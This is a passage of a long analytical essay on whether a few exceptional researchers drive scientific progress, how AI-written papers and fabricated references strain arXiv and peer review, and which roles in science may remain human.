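Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, quantified the inequality in 1963. Under his law, in a field with *n* authors, the square root of *n* write half the papers. In a field of 10,000 authors, 100 would write half the papers, and in a field of a million, only 1,000 would, or one author in a thousand. The law implies that science becomes more elitist as it grows, because a hundredfold rise in authors produces only ten times as many prolific ones.

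Price's law fits large fields poorly. About 15 million people published at least one scientific paper between 1996 and 2011, according to figures by John Ioannidis and others that Nintil reports. The law predicts that fewer than 4,000 of them wrote half the papers. But the 150,000 people who published every year, nearly forty times as many, accounted for only 40%.

Lotka's law, an older rule, fits better. Under this law, the number of authors with *k* papers is proportional to 1/*k*², so for every 100 people with one paper there are about 25 with two and one with ten. Price's law follows from it only if the most prolific author in a field of a million has written several hundred thousand papers. If nobody has written more than 1,000, Lotka's law implies that the top 25,000 or so people, 2.5% of the field, wrote half the papers.

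Both laws count papers regardless of importance, but the Newton hypothesis is about important ones. In the same data, the 150,000 steady publishers had their names on 87% of all papers with more than 1,000 citations. Co-authorship inflates that share, since a paper counts even if only one of its twenty authors is a steady publisher, but important papers still look considerably more concentrated among a few researchers than papers in general.

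### When star scientists disappear

A better test of whether particular people matter is to see what happens without them. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, at an average age of 61. They used the content of papers to identify the small subfields each had worked in, and compared these with similar subfields whose stars were still alive.

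Papers by the dead scientist's former collaborators fell by 20.7%. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%, and after five years the rise had offset the fall. The additional papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Most came from people new to the subfield, who applied ideas from elsewhere to its usual problems and seldom built on the star's work. Few of the stars could have blocked these newcomers directly. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on funding panels and three edited journals. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a leading figure.

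*Superstar Extinction*, an earlier study by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, found that collaborators suffer a lasting 5 to 8% decline in their quality-adjusted output after a star dies. So a star does raise the output of collaborators, but the later study suggests that the same star may hold back the whole subfield. This is strong evidence against the idea that any one person is indispensable, but weaker evidence against the importance of talent, because the outsiders who wrote the highly cited papers may have been exceptionally able too.

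Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, found more support for the importance of star scientists. The Nazi government dismissed many scientists from German universities, and Allied bombing later destroyed many of the universities' buildings. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much departments typically differed), and the damage lasted. Losing 10% of its facilities lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. Dismissing star scientists did much more harm than dismissing others. In a summary for LSE, Waldinger adds that science now relies on much more expensive equipment, so the comparison between scientists and facilities might be different today.

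The German and American results are compatible because they measure different things. A department can lose a star for good while the star's subfield carries on elsewhere, and many of the scientists the Nazis dismissed went on working abroad. Waldinger shows that a university should want stars, but the American deaths are better evidence about science as a whole, at least in the life sciences.

### What expansion did to the average researcher

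If talent is scarce, a growing profession will probably have to recruit less able people. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates that the average ability of American researchers fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017, while researchers' share of the workforce tripled. The paper presents this decline in ability as part of the reason researchers have become less productive on average.

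Nobody tested researchers' ability in 1960, so Ekerdt and Wu infer it from pay. In their economic model, people choose whether to go to college and then whether to go into research, partly based on what they would be good at. Researchers' earnings have become more unequal since 1960, which is consistent with less able people entering research. People who left research had also earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that researchers on the margin are less able than the average. Most of the estimated decline in researchers' average ability comes from the growth of college education. Among graduates, selection into research slightly raised the average.

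The estimate implies that ordinary researchers still contribute something. If the share of researchers triples while their average ability falls to 51% of what it was, their combined ability rises by a factor of 3 × 0.51, or about 1.5. If the original researchers stayed as good as before, each added researcher contributed roughly a quarter as much as an original one.

Pay is a rough guide to scientific ability, and many of the people in the data are industrial engineers who write few papers. In an appendix updated in July 2026, Ekerdt and Wu add two other kinds of evidence. Scientists and engineers from a later generation scored lower on a standard aptitude test than those from an earlier one, and their scores varied more, while other workers' scores showed no such change. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s also received about 43% fewer citations to their patents than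 those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. Ekerdt and Wu warn that the later inventors might simply have had less experience, or more to learn before they could invent anything.

### Discoveries that several people make at once

A well-known argument against the Newton hypothesis is that different people have made many of the same discoveries independently, as Newton and Gottfried Leibniz did with calculus. If two people find the same thing within a few years of each other, then neither was essential to its discovery. Perhaps discoveries happen once earlier work has made them possible, and chance determines who makes them.

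Cole and Cole accepted that other scientists would eventually have made any given discovery, but argued that some scientists are much harder to replace than others because far fewer people could do the same work. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, but Leibniz was hardly an average mathematician, so the example shows only that at least two people could invent it.

Multiple discovery can be common even when only a few people are capable of making major advances. Suppose that only five people in the world could solve a certain problem, and that each has an even chance of doing so within ten years. On average two or three of them will succeed, so the problem will often be solved more than once. The chance that at least one succeeds is 97%, and if one of the five dies it drops only to 94%. Any one of them is therefore dispensable, but if all five leave science, nobody solves the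 problem.

Multiple discovery is strong evidence that major advances don't depend on any one person, but only weak evidence against the view that a small elite produces them. In many cases, losing one exceptional person delays a discovery by some years rather than preventing it. An AI that made the same discovery would often bring it forward by a similar amount of time.

### How much volume adds at the top

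Even if only the best papers matter, writing more papers might raise the quality of the best ones, just as the fastest runner in a larger country tends to be faster. The size of the improvement depends on how the quality of papers is distributed. If science went from a million papers to 100 million, all drawn from the same distribution, the improvement would be roughly the gap between the quality that one paper in a million reaches and the quality that one in 100 million reaches.

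| Distribution of quality | One paper in a million | One paper in 100 million | Gain at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 4.75 standard deviations above average | 5.61 standard deviations | 0.86 standard deviations |
| Log-normal, with a log standard deviation of 1 | 116 times the median | 274 times the median | 2.4 times |
| Pareto, with exponent 2 | 1,000 times the minimum | 10,000 times the minimum | 10 times |

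If the quality of papers follows a bell curve, very good papers are so rare that a hundredfold increase in papers would make the best one only slightly better. A Pareto distribution has a heavy tail, so extreme values are much more common. With exponent 2, the share of papers above quality *x* is 1/*x*², so the level that one paper in *N* exceeds is the square root of *N*, and a hundredfold increase in papers raises it tenfold. A log-normal distribution falls between the two. Nintil reports that William Shockley, a Nobel laureate in physics, found a roughly log-normal pattern in the number of papers and patents that scientists at Los Alamos and Brookhaven produced, although these counts are weak evidence about quality.

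If paper quality follows a Pareto distribution, increasing the number of papers raises the quality of the best ones more when a few papers hold more of the total quality. A hundredfold rise in papers multiplies the quality of the best ones by 100 times the share of total quality that the top 1% hold. With an exponent of 2, that share is a tenth, which gives the tenfold gain. If the share were half, the gain would be fiftyfold.

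This counts against the Newton hypothesis only if every new paper comes from the same distribution. The hypothesis started from the dominance of a few papers and concluded that the number of papers hardly matters. If breakthroughs are largely luck, each extra paper is another chance at one, whoever or whatever writes it. If they come from exceptional people, the extra papers come from a distribution without the heavy tail, and a hundred million of them may not contain one breakthrough.

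Some evidence suggests that the differences between people are real and visible early. *Will The University Endowment Tax Slow Scientific Progress?* reports that the rankings MIT's economics department gave its PhD applicants strongly predicted their success in research many years later. Luck alone can't explain that success, because a committee can't predict luck. But graduates of the top eight American programmes produced 60 to 75% more publications, adjusted for impact, than comparable graduates of other American programmes, so some of what looks like talent seems to come from teaching, colleagues or resources.

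### Three cases for AI

On this view, AI's effect on scientific progress depends on which researchers it can match or help. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers who make 100 major advances a decade, ten exceptional people make 95 of them and the other 990 make the remaining five.

| What AI does | Major advances per decade |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 |
| Matches the average author and adds 990 of them | 105 |
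| Doubles the output of the ten best people | 195 |
| Matches the best people and adds 990 of them | 9,505 if output grows with labour; 955 if it grows with the square root |

When AI matches the average author, the number of papers may double or more while major advances rise by 5%. Fujimura's AI-written papers, which were competent and rather predictable, would fit this case. Scale could weaken the prediction, because with a hundred times as much ordinary labour, the same arithmetic gives 595 advances instead of 100. But this arithmetic counts each copy of a model as a different person. Some of the extra physicists whom Cole and Meyer studied might have turned out to be exceptional, whereas copies of an average model are all average and would often find the same things. Varied instructions and random choices would make the copies differ somewhat, and if luck matters more than the Newton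 hypothesis allows, that might be enough to produce many more major advances.

AI that serves the few best scientists could change science a great deal without writing many papers. The doubling in the table assumes that AI takes over half of their work and that they spend all the time saved on further discoveries, though some of that time would surely go elsewhere. The studies of star scientists who died also point to a risk. If the mere presence of a leading scientist discourages outsiders, one with a staff of AI agents might discourage them more, and the subfield would lose their fresh ideas.

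The largest change would come if AI matched the best researchers, because exceptional people are scarce and a model can be copied. There would be as many functional equivalents of Gell-Mann as there were chips to run them. The lower figure in the table uses Cotra's square-root rule, and even that roughly tenfold rise would be transformative. AI has arguably reached this level in parts of mathematics, though METR did not find that it had done so at Anthropic in October.

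If the Newton hypothesis is right, AI's share of papers hardly matters, but the arrival of a first-rate AI researcher would matter more than almost anything else. But the studies of star scientists found that when a leading figure died, the gains came from people who had read different things and approached the old problems differently. A million copies of one AI researcher would share the same training and probably many of the same blind spots, so they might need rivals, human or artificial, to notice what they had missed.

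## The case that more papers could slow science

Even if a few people make most of the major discoveries, a flood of ordinary papers could slow science, because someone has to look at a paper before deciding to ignore it. In *Could AI slow science?*, the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) argue that scientists may already be producing papers faster than they can absorb them, so tools that speed up production could make things worse. They compare this to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth.

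### Many more papers, few more breakthroughs

Scientists published about 500 times as many papers in 2015 as in 1900, by Kapoor and Narayanan's figures, and investment in research and development by the seven largest funding countries quadrupled between 2000 and 2021. Progress doesn't seem to have kept up, which Kapoor and Narayanan call the production-progress paradox. Nobody can count progress directly, so they collected five indirect measures from other researchers.

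| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Disruptive papers and patents | A shrinking share of the total, but a roughly constant number |
| Different phrases in the titles of papers | Increased until the early 2000s, then stagnated |
| Scientists' ratings of Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s | Later discoveries about as important as earlier ones |
| Share of Nobel-winning discoveries published in the 20 years before the prize | Fell from 90% in 1970 to 50% in 2015 |
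| Economic growth, crop yields and similar gains, per researcher | Falling |

All five measures have weaknesses. The first, by Park and colleagues, counts a paper as disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing the work it built on. Changes in citation habits could therefore look like a loss of originality, and AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein shapes, scores as not disruptive. The fall in recent Nobel-winning work could mean that discoveries now take longer to win recognition. Kapoor and Narayanan accept these problems but think progress has clearly slowed relative to the people and money going into science. They are less sure whether it has slowed in total.

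Even a clear slowdown wouldn't show that the extra papers caused it. Ideas may be getting harder to find, in which case publishing less would slow science further. Kapoor and Narayanan are unconvinced by this explanation because new fields such as molecular biology and climate science keep bringing new easy questions, and because people have declared whole sciences nearly complete just before a revolution, as they did with physics in the 1890s. But new fields might open up more slowly than the number of researchers grows. The case against more papers therefore depends on how they could hinder research in practice.

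### Readers have limited time

A scientist can read only so many papers a year. Kapoor and Narayanan cite work by Chu and Evans, who argue that when a field publishes too many papers, its members rely on the ones that are already famous. New ideas then have trouble attracting enough readers to change the field.

This is less obvious than it sounds, because the number of people writing papers has grown even faster than the number of papers, so the average paper may have as many potential readers as ever. A hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers, who each write two papers a year and read 100, illustrates the change.

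| Field | New papers a year | Readers per paper | Share of new papers each researcher reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original field | 2,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Ten times as many researchers | 20,000 | 50 | 0.5% |
| Same researchers, ten times as many papers | 20,000 | 5 | 0.5% |

Past growth resembled the second row, where papers still find readers but those readers have read fewer of the same papers. Two researchers who choose what to read at random would have five new papers a year in common in the original field, but only one every two years in the larger field, so the papers that everybody knows are mostly old. A large field can reduce this problem by splitting into specialities. AI-written papers would move the field towards the third row, where each paper also loses nine-tenths of its human readers, and splitting the field wouldn't bring them back.

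Career incentives make this worse. Judging researchers by how many papers they publish favours safe projects over risky ones that might yield a single paper after years of work. Rzhetsky and colleagues, whom Kapoor and Narayanan cite, found that biomedical researchers increasingly concentrate on molecules already considered important. If AI makes safe papers quicker to write, anyone who spends years on one difficult idea will look even less productive. Some AI researchers already put their names on close to 100 papers a year, and Kapoor and Narayanan see a possible benefit if this spreads, because universities may have to stop judging researchers by the number of papers they publish.

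### arXiv's limit on submissions

The strain is easiest to see at arXiv, where volunteers screen every paper. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. arXiv also received almost 9,000 support tickets that month, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), its announcement of a new submission limit. Since 1 October, each person may submit at most two papers a calendar month and have at most three under consideration at once.

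Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Before AI, the time it took to write a paper limited most people's submissions, so moderators only occasionally had to step in. Gault (2026) reports that arXiv also set the limit because it was receiving more "thin papers of narrow scope", more sets of papers carved out of a single study, and more dense papers written by AI. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small proportion of authors were taking up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time, and that good papers could wait days or weeks as a result. Under an earlier rule, authors risk a year's suspension if a paper contains clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist (CERN Courier, 2026).

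Despite the author cap, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4% more than in September, compared with an average monthly increase of about 3% over the previous two years. The cap had no visible effect on the total, though one month is too short to test it.

The rules partly explain why, since a person can still submit 24 papers a year, nearly five times what Lemire remembered from a highly productive professor. The limit also applies only to the person who submits the paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by having different co-authors submit. Some of the growth may also have little to do with AI-written text. Avasthi (2026) reports that submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years.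 That may be partly because so many more people now study AI.

Avasthi objects to the principle of arXiv's limit on submissions, which counts rejected papers too. She argues that it lets volunteers' spare time determine how much science enters the record, when people working with AI can get from one result to the next in days. Her objection is strongest for careful researchers who work fast, because the limit applies equally to them and to careless ones.

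### Crowding where data are plentiful

AI could also affect which problems scientists work on. The largest study of this is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), whose final version appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. From titles and abstracts, a language model identified 310,957 papers (0.75%) that used AI as a research tool.

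Individual scientists seemed to benefit from using AI. Those who used it published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. These differences may arise because ambitious scientists adopt new tools sooner. The advantage in papers and citations remained when Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers, but they acknowledge they can't fully establish cause and effect.

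The researchers measured the range of topics by representing each paper as a point in a mathematical space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and calculating how wide a region a batch of papers covered. The region was 4.63% narrower for papers that used AI than for other papers. They also checked how often papers that cite the same earlier work cite one another. The rate was 22% lower when the earlier work had used AI. Researchers in a developing field usually respond to one another, but those citing AI papers more often responded only to the original paper, and sometimes did overlapping work without noticing.

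The 4.63% compares two groups of papers, one of which makes up less than 1% of the total, so it doesn't measure how much science as a whole has narrowed. Science would narrow only if scientists gave up other topics to write the AI papers, which is plausible when AI brings so many more citations.

Hao and colleagues found that AI research crowded into topics where data were abundant, and that this abundance explained the crowding better than the topics' popularity or funding priority did. This may partly reflect older tools, since the most common methods in the study included support vector machines and convolutional neural networks, which find patterns in large sets of examples. The analysis of the period since ChatGPT points the same way but is preliminary. A language model can work on a theory or a handful of documents, so it needn't have the same bias towards large datasets. But an autonomous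 system without a laboratory depends entirely on existing data, as Fujimura's did.

### Good prose as a sign of quality

Editors and readers with too many papers need quick ways to guess which are good, and careful writing used to be one. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether careful writing is still a useful sign of quality. They collected 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law), and used software to identify abstracts that a language model had probably helped to write. They then compared how each author's output changed after the first such paper with the change for similar authors who showed no sign of using a model.

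Output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN. It rose most, by up to 89.3%, for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, and by as little as 23.7% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. This suggests that models save the most time for people who write in a second language, and some of the extra papers may be good research that poor English would have delayed. The estimates could be too high, because someone who happens to be writing a lot gives the software more chances to detect AI use, so the first detection may come at an unusually productive time.

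Kusumegi and colleagues judged the quality of preprints posted since the start of 2023 by whether they had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Among preprints written without a language model, those with longer words and sentences were more likely to have been published this way, but the pattern reversed among preprints written with one. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine learning conference showed the same reversal.

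These results compare plainer and more elaborate papers within each group, so they don't show that papers written with AI were worse on average. The preprints also had at most 18 months to get published. But the results do show that elaborate prose had become misleading in papers written with a model, and a busy editor often can't tell which papers those are. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will instead rely more on authors' reputations and universities. That would strengthen the Matthew effect and take away much of what scientists who write in a second language had gained from models.

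### Errors that spread

A flawed paper does more damage when others build on it. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that reviewers seldom look at the code behind a result, even though much of the science in computational research is done in the code. By their count, machine learning had led to errors in more than 600 papers across 30 fields before generative AI arrived. One common mistake was testing a model on data used to train it, which makes it look more accurate than it is. Roberts and colleagues, whom they cite, examined over 400 papers that used AI to diagnose COVID-19 and found that none had produced a clinically useful tool, because of methodological flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (2025), sent to the offices of two US senators, uses such failures to argue for spending on quality rather than on faster adoption of AI.

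People made most of those mistakes, using older tools. Language models have added references to papers that don't exist, a new kind of error that is unusually easy to count. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. They searched for each title in several databases. Some genuine titles can't be found because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so they took the share of titles missing before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the increase above it.

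By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% on PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN. If those trends continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained about 147,000 non-existent references in 2025. Most of the affected papers contained only a few, so removing the worst papers would not have solved the problem.

Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists. The researchers also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that were later published in journals and found that 85.3% of the non-existent references remained in the published versions.

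Copying makes a false reference harder to detect. After several papers have cited a non-existent title, Google Scholar may list it, and an author who looks it up will find apparent confirmation that it exists. Even Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as genuine if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it consistently, so their count would miss the most widely copied fabrications.

A separate audit of almost 2.5 million papers, led by Maxim Topaz at Columbia University, found a similar trend but a much lower rate. It found at least one fabricated reference in one in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 (Retraction Watch, *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*).

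| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

Zhao and colleagues found that the share of affected papers rose by 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on the collection. Even the smallest increase is about nine times Topaz's rate for 2025. Topaz's team used AI to set aside references that only had formatting problems, which may have made its count stricter. The true rate is therefore very uncertain, but both teams found a steep rise, sharpest from mid-2024.

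A made-up reference shows that nobody checked the reference list properly, which is a reason to doubt the code and statistics too, though it doesn't make the paper's main result wrong. Made-up references are also among the easiest errors to find. A real paper cited for a claim it doesn't contain is much harder to catch, because someone has to read that paper.

### Using AI to check and filter papers

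AI could make papers easier to review as well as to write, but if it raises the share of poor submissions, reviewing would also have to become much more accurate to maintain the quality of what is published. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 good papers and 1,000 poor ones, and its reviewers accept 80% of the good and 20% of the poor. It publishes 1,000 papers, of which 80% are good. If poor submissions rise to 10,000 and the reviewers are as accurate as before, it publishes 2,800 papers, of which only 29% are good. To get back to 80% while still accepting the same number of good papers, the reviewers would have to accept just 2% of the poor ones.

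This looks most achievable where a check has a definite answer. Proof checkers already provide one in mathematics, and Zhao and colleagues think publishers could greatly reduce non-existent references by adopting automated tools. AI can also re-run an analysis, as the reviewing model did for Fujimura's five papers, though all five were designed to run on a laptop. Kapoor and Narayanan mention two projects, Black Spatula and YesNoError, that use AI to look for flaws in published papers. The time such tools save will depend on how often they raise false alarms, since a person may have to investigate each one.

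Judging whether a paper matters is harder. The two AI models that scored Fujimura's final papers differed on average by more than one point out of ten, enough to change a decision. Kusumegi and colleagues consider it an open question whether AI reviewers would help editors focus on substance or cause new problems. For now, AI has added to the human workload in publishing. *AI in scientific publishing* (2026), an article in *Science*, describes how human checking of AI-generated papers has become a bottleneck that makes publishing slower and more expensive.

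The evidence on whether AI helps readers find papers is more encouraging. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, and Kusumegi and colleagues analyzed 246 million arXiv views and downloads to see how readers' choices changed. Compared with people arriving from Google, Bing users began to open books 26.3% more often, as well as slightly newer papers and papers with fewer citations. Authors who started writing with language models also cited somewhat newer work, and that work was no more famous than what they had cited before. These findings suggest that AI doesn't always direct readers to the same well-known papers.

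Zhao and colleagues found signs of the opposite pattern. In papers with fabricated references, even the genuine ones favoured prominent authors. But the people who wrote those papers evidently didn't check the model's output, so Kusumegi's results are probably a better guide to ordinary users. Those results describe the first generation of AI search, though, and a filter that learns what each reader likes could just as easily narrow their reading.

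One reader of Kapoor and Narayanan's essay objected that it was about systems like those of July 2025, while AI leaders were making predictions about far more capable ones. This is a fair criticism of much of the evidence. Hao's study mostly covers older machine learning, the preprints Kusumegi studied end in June 2024, and the references Zhao studied end in August 2025. All three studies look at people using AI as a tool, and a better model might invent fewer references and write better code than the people it replaces.

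The shortage of attention, by contrast, depends on the number of papers, so it would remain even if every paper were good. It would ease only if AI did the reading as well as the writing. A model can go through a whole field's output, which no person can do, and other AI systems could then build on new work that no human had noticed. Human reading time would then slow science only where people had to understand a result before anyone could use it.

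## The case that people will remain necessary to science

The view that science will keep needing people rests on two claims. The first is that people will stay useful because AI lacks some ability, such as choosing a good question or handling a live mouse. Better AI could make this false. The second is that people should stay involved even if AI can do all the work, because they want to understand the world and decide their own future. No advance in AI could refute this second claim, but competition could make it harder to act on.

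In *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao quotes Britain's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences, which expects people to remain essential for identifying promising questions, providing key ideas, judging whether AI's results are reliable and developing mathematical understanding. AI might acquire the first three abilities. But if "understanding" means human understanding, only people can have it, and the question is how much it is worth.

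### Five roles and what would end them

The Transmitter's essay on mass-produced science lists five roles for people and a condition that would end each one.

| Role | What people do now | What would end the role |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Choose questions and allocate resources | AI knows better than people which questions people want answered |
| Refining concepts | Turn a vague question into one that data can answer | AI surpasses people at this kind of reasoning |
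| Experiments | Handle equipment, samples and animals | Robots surpass people at physical experiments |
| Validation | Check that the statistics support the stated conclusion | Readers trust AI more than people to separate truth from hype |
| Filtering | Pick out the papers worth reading | Readers trust AI more than people to guide them |

AI can already pose questions, so whether it can set the direction of research depends on whether it poses good ones. In *The Future of Mathematics*, Avigad (2026) gives an example of a choice that no current training method could have rewarded. In 1853 Bernhard Riemann offered Carl Friedrich Gauss three topics for a lecture, and Gauss reportedly picked the one Riemann was least prepared for. The lecture founded a new kind of geometry, which Einstein needed decades later for general relativity. That is too late to serve as a reward in reinforcement learning.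 But neither Riemann nor Gauss lived to see Einstein's theory, so their judgement must have come from somewhere else, and a model trained on the same kind of mathematics they knew might acquire some of it.

Refining concepts looks like a less secure role for people because it can be done entirely on a computer, whereas experiments on animal behaviour will probably need human hands for many years. Neuroscientists define even simple words such as "activity" and "correlation" in several ways, and the choice of definition can change the answer to a question. According to The Transmitter, current models are helpful at refining concepts but not yet as good as people.

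Validation gets harder when analysis takes little effort. If 1,000 AI agents each test a different false hypothesis at the usual 5% threshold, about 50 will get a significant result by chance. The Transmitter suggests letting AI explore a public dataset, then confirming its hypotheses on private data. A second test at the same threshold would leave two or three of the 50 false positives. Someone would still have to check that the resulting paper claims no more than the statistics support, since authors have a reason to exaggerate.

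The last two conditions in the table concern trust in AI, which may not match its ability. Readers might trust an AI reviewer that doesn't deserve it, or reject one that is better than any person, so people could give up these roles too early or keep them too long.

### Spinners and weavers

The Transmitter compares pure mathematicians to spinners in the Industrial Revolution, and experimental biologists to hand-loom weavers. Machines took over spinning from the 1760s, and spinners' fortunes fell. Weavers then prospered because yarn was cheap and machines couldn't yet replace them, and new people joined the trade. Power looms ended the boom in the early 1800s.

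Weavers prospered from cheaper yarn because they used it. The comparison works better within a field than between mathematics and biology, because few biologists are waiting for new theorems but all of them need data analysis. Data analysts are then the spinners, and their colleagues at the bench are the weavers. Suppose a laboratory spends 40% of its grant on analysis and 60% on experiments. If analysis became free, the same grant would pay for two-thirds more experiments, and the laboratory would want more people to run them.

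The weaving analogy works less well for consumers. People could judge a shirt by wearing it, but a patient can't tell a sound drug trial from a flawed one, so the benefits of cheaper research depend on validation. The weavers' boom also lasted for decades, while The Transmitter says the transition in science could take 30 years, 30 months or 30 weeks. A student who started a doctorate during a short boom might finish after it had ended. And weavers didn't need years of spinning to learn their trade, whereas most senior scientists began with the kind of work that AI may take over.

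### Judgement and execution

The economist Johan Fourie models a similar rise and fall in *AI and the Research Team* (2026). In his model, a laboratory combines its leader's judgement, *C*, with execution, *X*, meaning the experiments, coding, data collection and proofs that assistants do. At his benchmark values, output is *C*^0.4 × *X*^0.6, so doubling execution alone raises output by about half. AI does a growing share of the execution at a tenth of the cost of a person. The lower cost leads the laboratory to take on more work, which creates jobs for assistants, but each piece of work needs fewer of them.

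If AI could eventually do all the execution, the number of assistants would peak when the automated share reached

(*b* − *r*) / (*b*(1 − *r*)),

where *b* is the exponent on execution, 0.6, and *r* is the cost of AI relative to a person, 0.1. That gives about 93%. The table shows what happens on the way there, counting the starting level as 1. The last column changes one of Fourie's assumptions by giving the laboratory a fixed budget.

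| Share of execution automated | Total execution, budget free to grow | Assistants, budget free to grow | Assistants, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 2.2 | 0.91 |
| 90% | 64 | 6.4 | 0.53 |
| 93% | 93 | 6.5 | 0.43 |
| 99% | 255 | 2.5 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 316 | 0 | 0 |

At the peak, the laboratory would spend about 15 times as much on execution as it did at the start, which few funders would allow. If the budget is fixed, the number of assistants falls from the beginning. Whether junior scientists get a boom like the one weavers had therefore depends largely on whether funding grows.

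Principal investigators, the scientists who lead laboratories, do better in the model. Full automation multiplies a leader's output by about 32 if the budget can grow and by about 4 if it can't. Good judgement becomes more valuable because it directs more work. But the model assumes that AI can't supply that judgement, and if it could, leaders would be as replaceable as their assistants.

In some fields, the number of assistants may never peak and then fall. In Fourie's version, it rises and then levels off if more than about 7% of the execution always needs a person. Fourie made a rough estimate of that share by scoring 3,600 abstracts from 30 fields for physical work. Only seven fields fell below the threshold, among them algebra, theoretical computer science and political science.

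Early data don't settle whether the model is right. Fourie followed 2,279 principal investigators through 36,186 preprints and found no detectable effect of AI on the number of authors per paper up to December 2025. He thinks this was too early to expect one, because the surge in coding agents came that same month, according to a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists. That is reasonable, but finding no effect is also consistent with the model being wrong. He forecasts that teams in algebra and number theory and in theoretical computer science will stop growing around 2028 if AI adoption eventually reaches 100%. If adoption levels off between 80% and 100%, the chance that team size peaks is only about half.

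### Human understanding as the goal

In July 2026 Tao asked the International Congress of Mathematicians to assume that AI could soon do a reasonable share of mathematical research, and to consider what mathematicians wanted from their subject. In the essay that followed, *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) lists goals such as solving problems, building theories, understanding the world and training successors. Progress on one used to bring progress on the others, so solved problems were a fair measure of them all. Tao expects AI to weaken the link between these goals. He cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable when people make it a target.

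He divides problem solving into five stages, in which mathematicians find a proof, verify it, explain it clearly, absorb it into their own work and put it in textbooks. AI has done most to speed up the first two, so proofs are starting to pile up. The Erdős problems website, which collects open problems, already has dozens of AI-generated proofs, and in many cases no expert has offered to vouch for them.

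Tao's rule of thumb is that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, even if a computer has verified the proof. Journals that adopted this rule could publish only as many results as people could master. AI might still write most mathematics papers, but human authors would have to learn to explain them.

Solving problems indiscriminately could also damage a field, by removing the reason to explore a subject before anyone has learned much from it. This can happen without AI. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) recalls announcing a theorem at the bottom of a conference slide but never writing up the proof. He later decided that claiming the result had left nobody else with an incentive to write one. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) and 24 other Fields medallists warn that mass-produced true-or-false answers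 "could destroy fertile ground". Willison (2026) quotes Tao as saying that even a rumour about someone's project can now set off a massive AI effort to solve the problem first. Researchers might respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves.

Mathematics will never run out of problems, as Tao told an audience at Harvard, according to FAS Current's *In a dark moment for mathematics* (2026). The worry must therefore be about running out of good problems, which are hard enough to require new ideas but still within reach.

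The economist Joshua Gans is unconvinced that AI will harm mathematics by solving its open problems. In *The Mathematicians are struggling*, Gans (2026) points out that when Grigori Perelman solved a Millennium Prize problem by himself, mathematicians awarded him a Fields Medal and nobody lamented the loss of the problem. *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) gives an even clearer example of a solution that helped. Maryna Viazovska solved a problem that Cohn had worked on for years, and her ideas opened up new work for him and others. But mathematicians had time to absorb both results. Hundreds of AI solutions in a few months, many of them badly explained, could have a different effect. So far the evidence of harm is mostly testimony from worried mathematicians.

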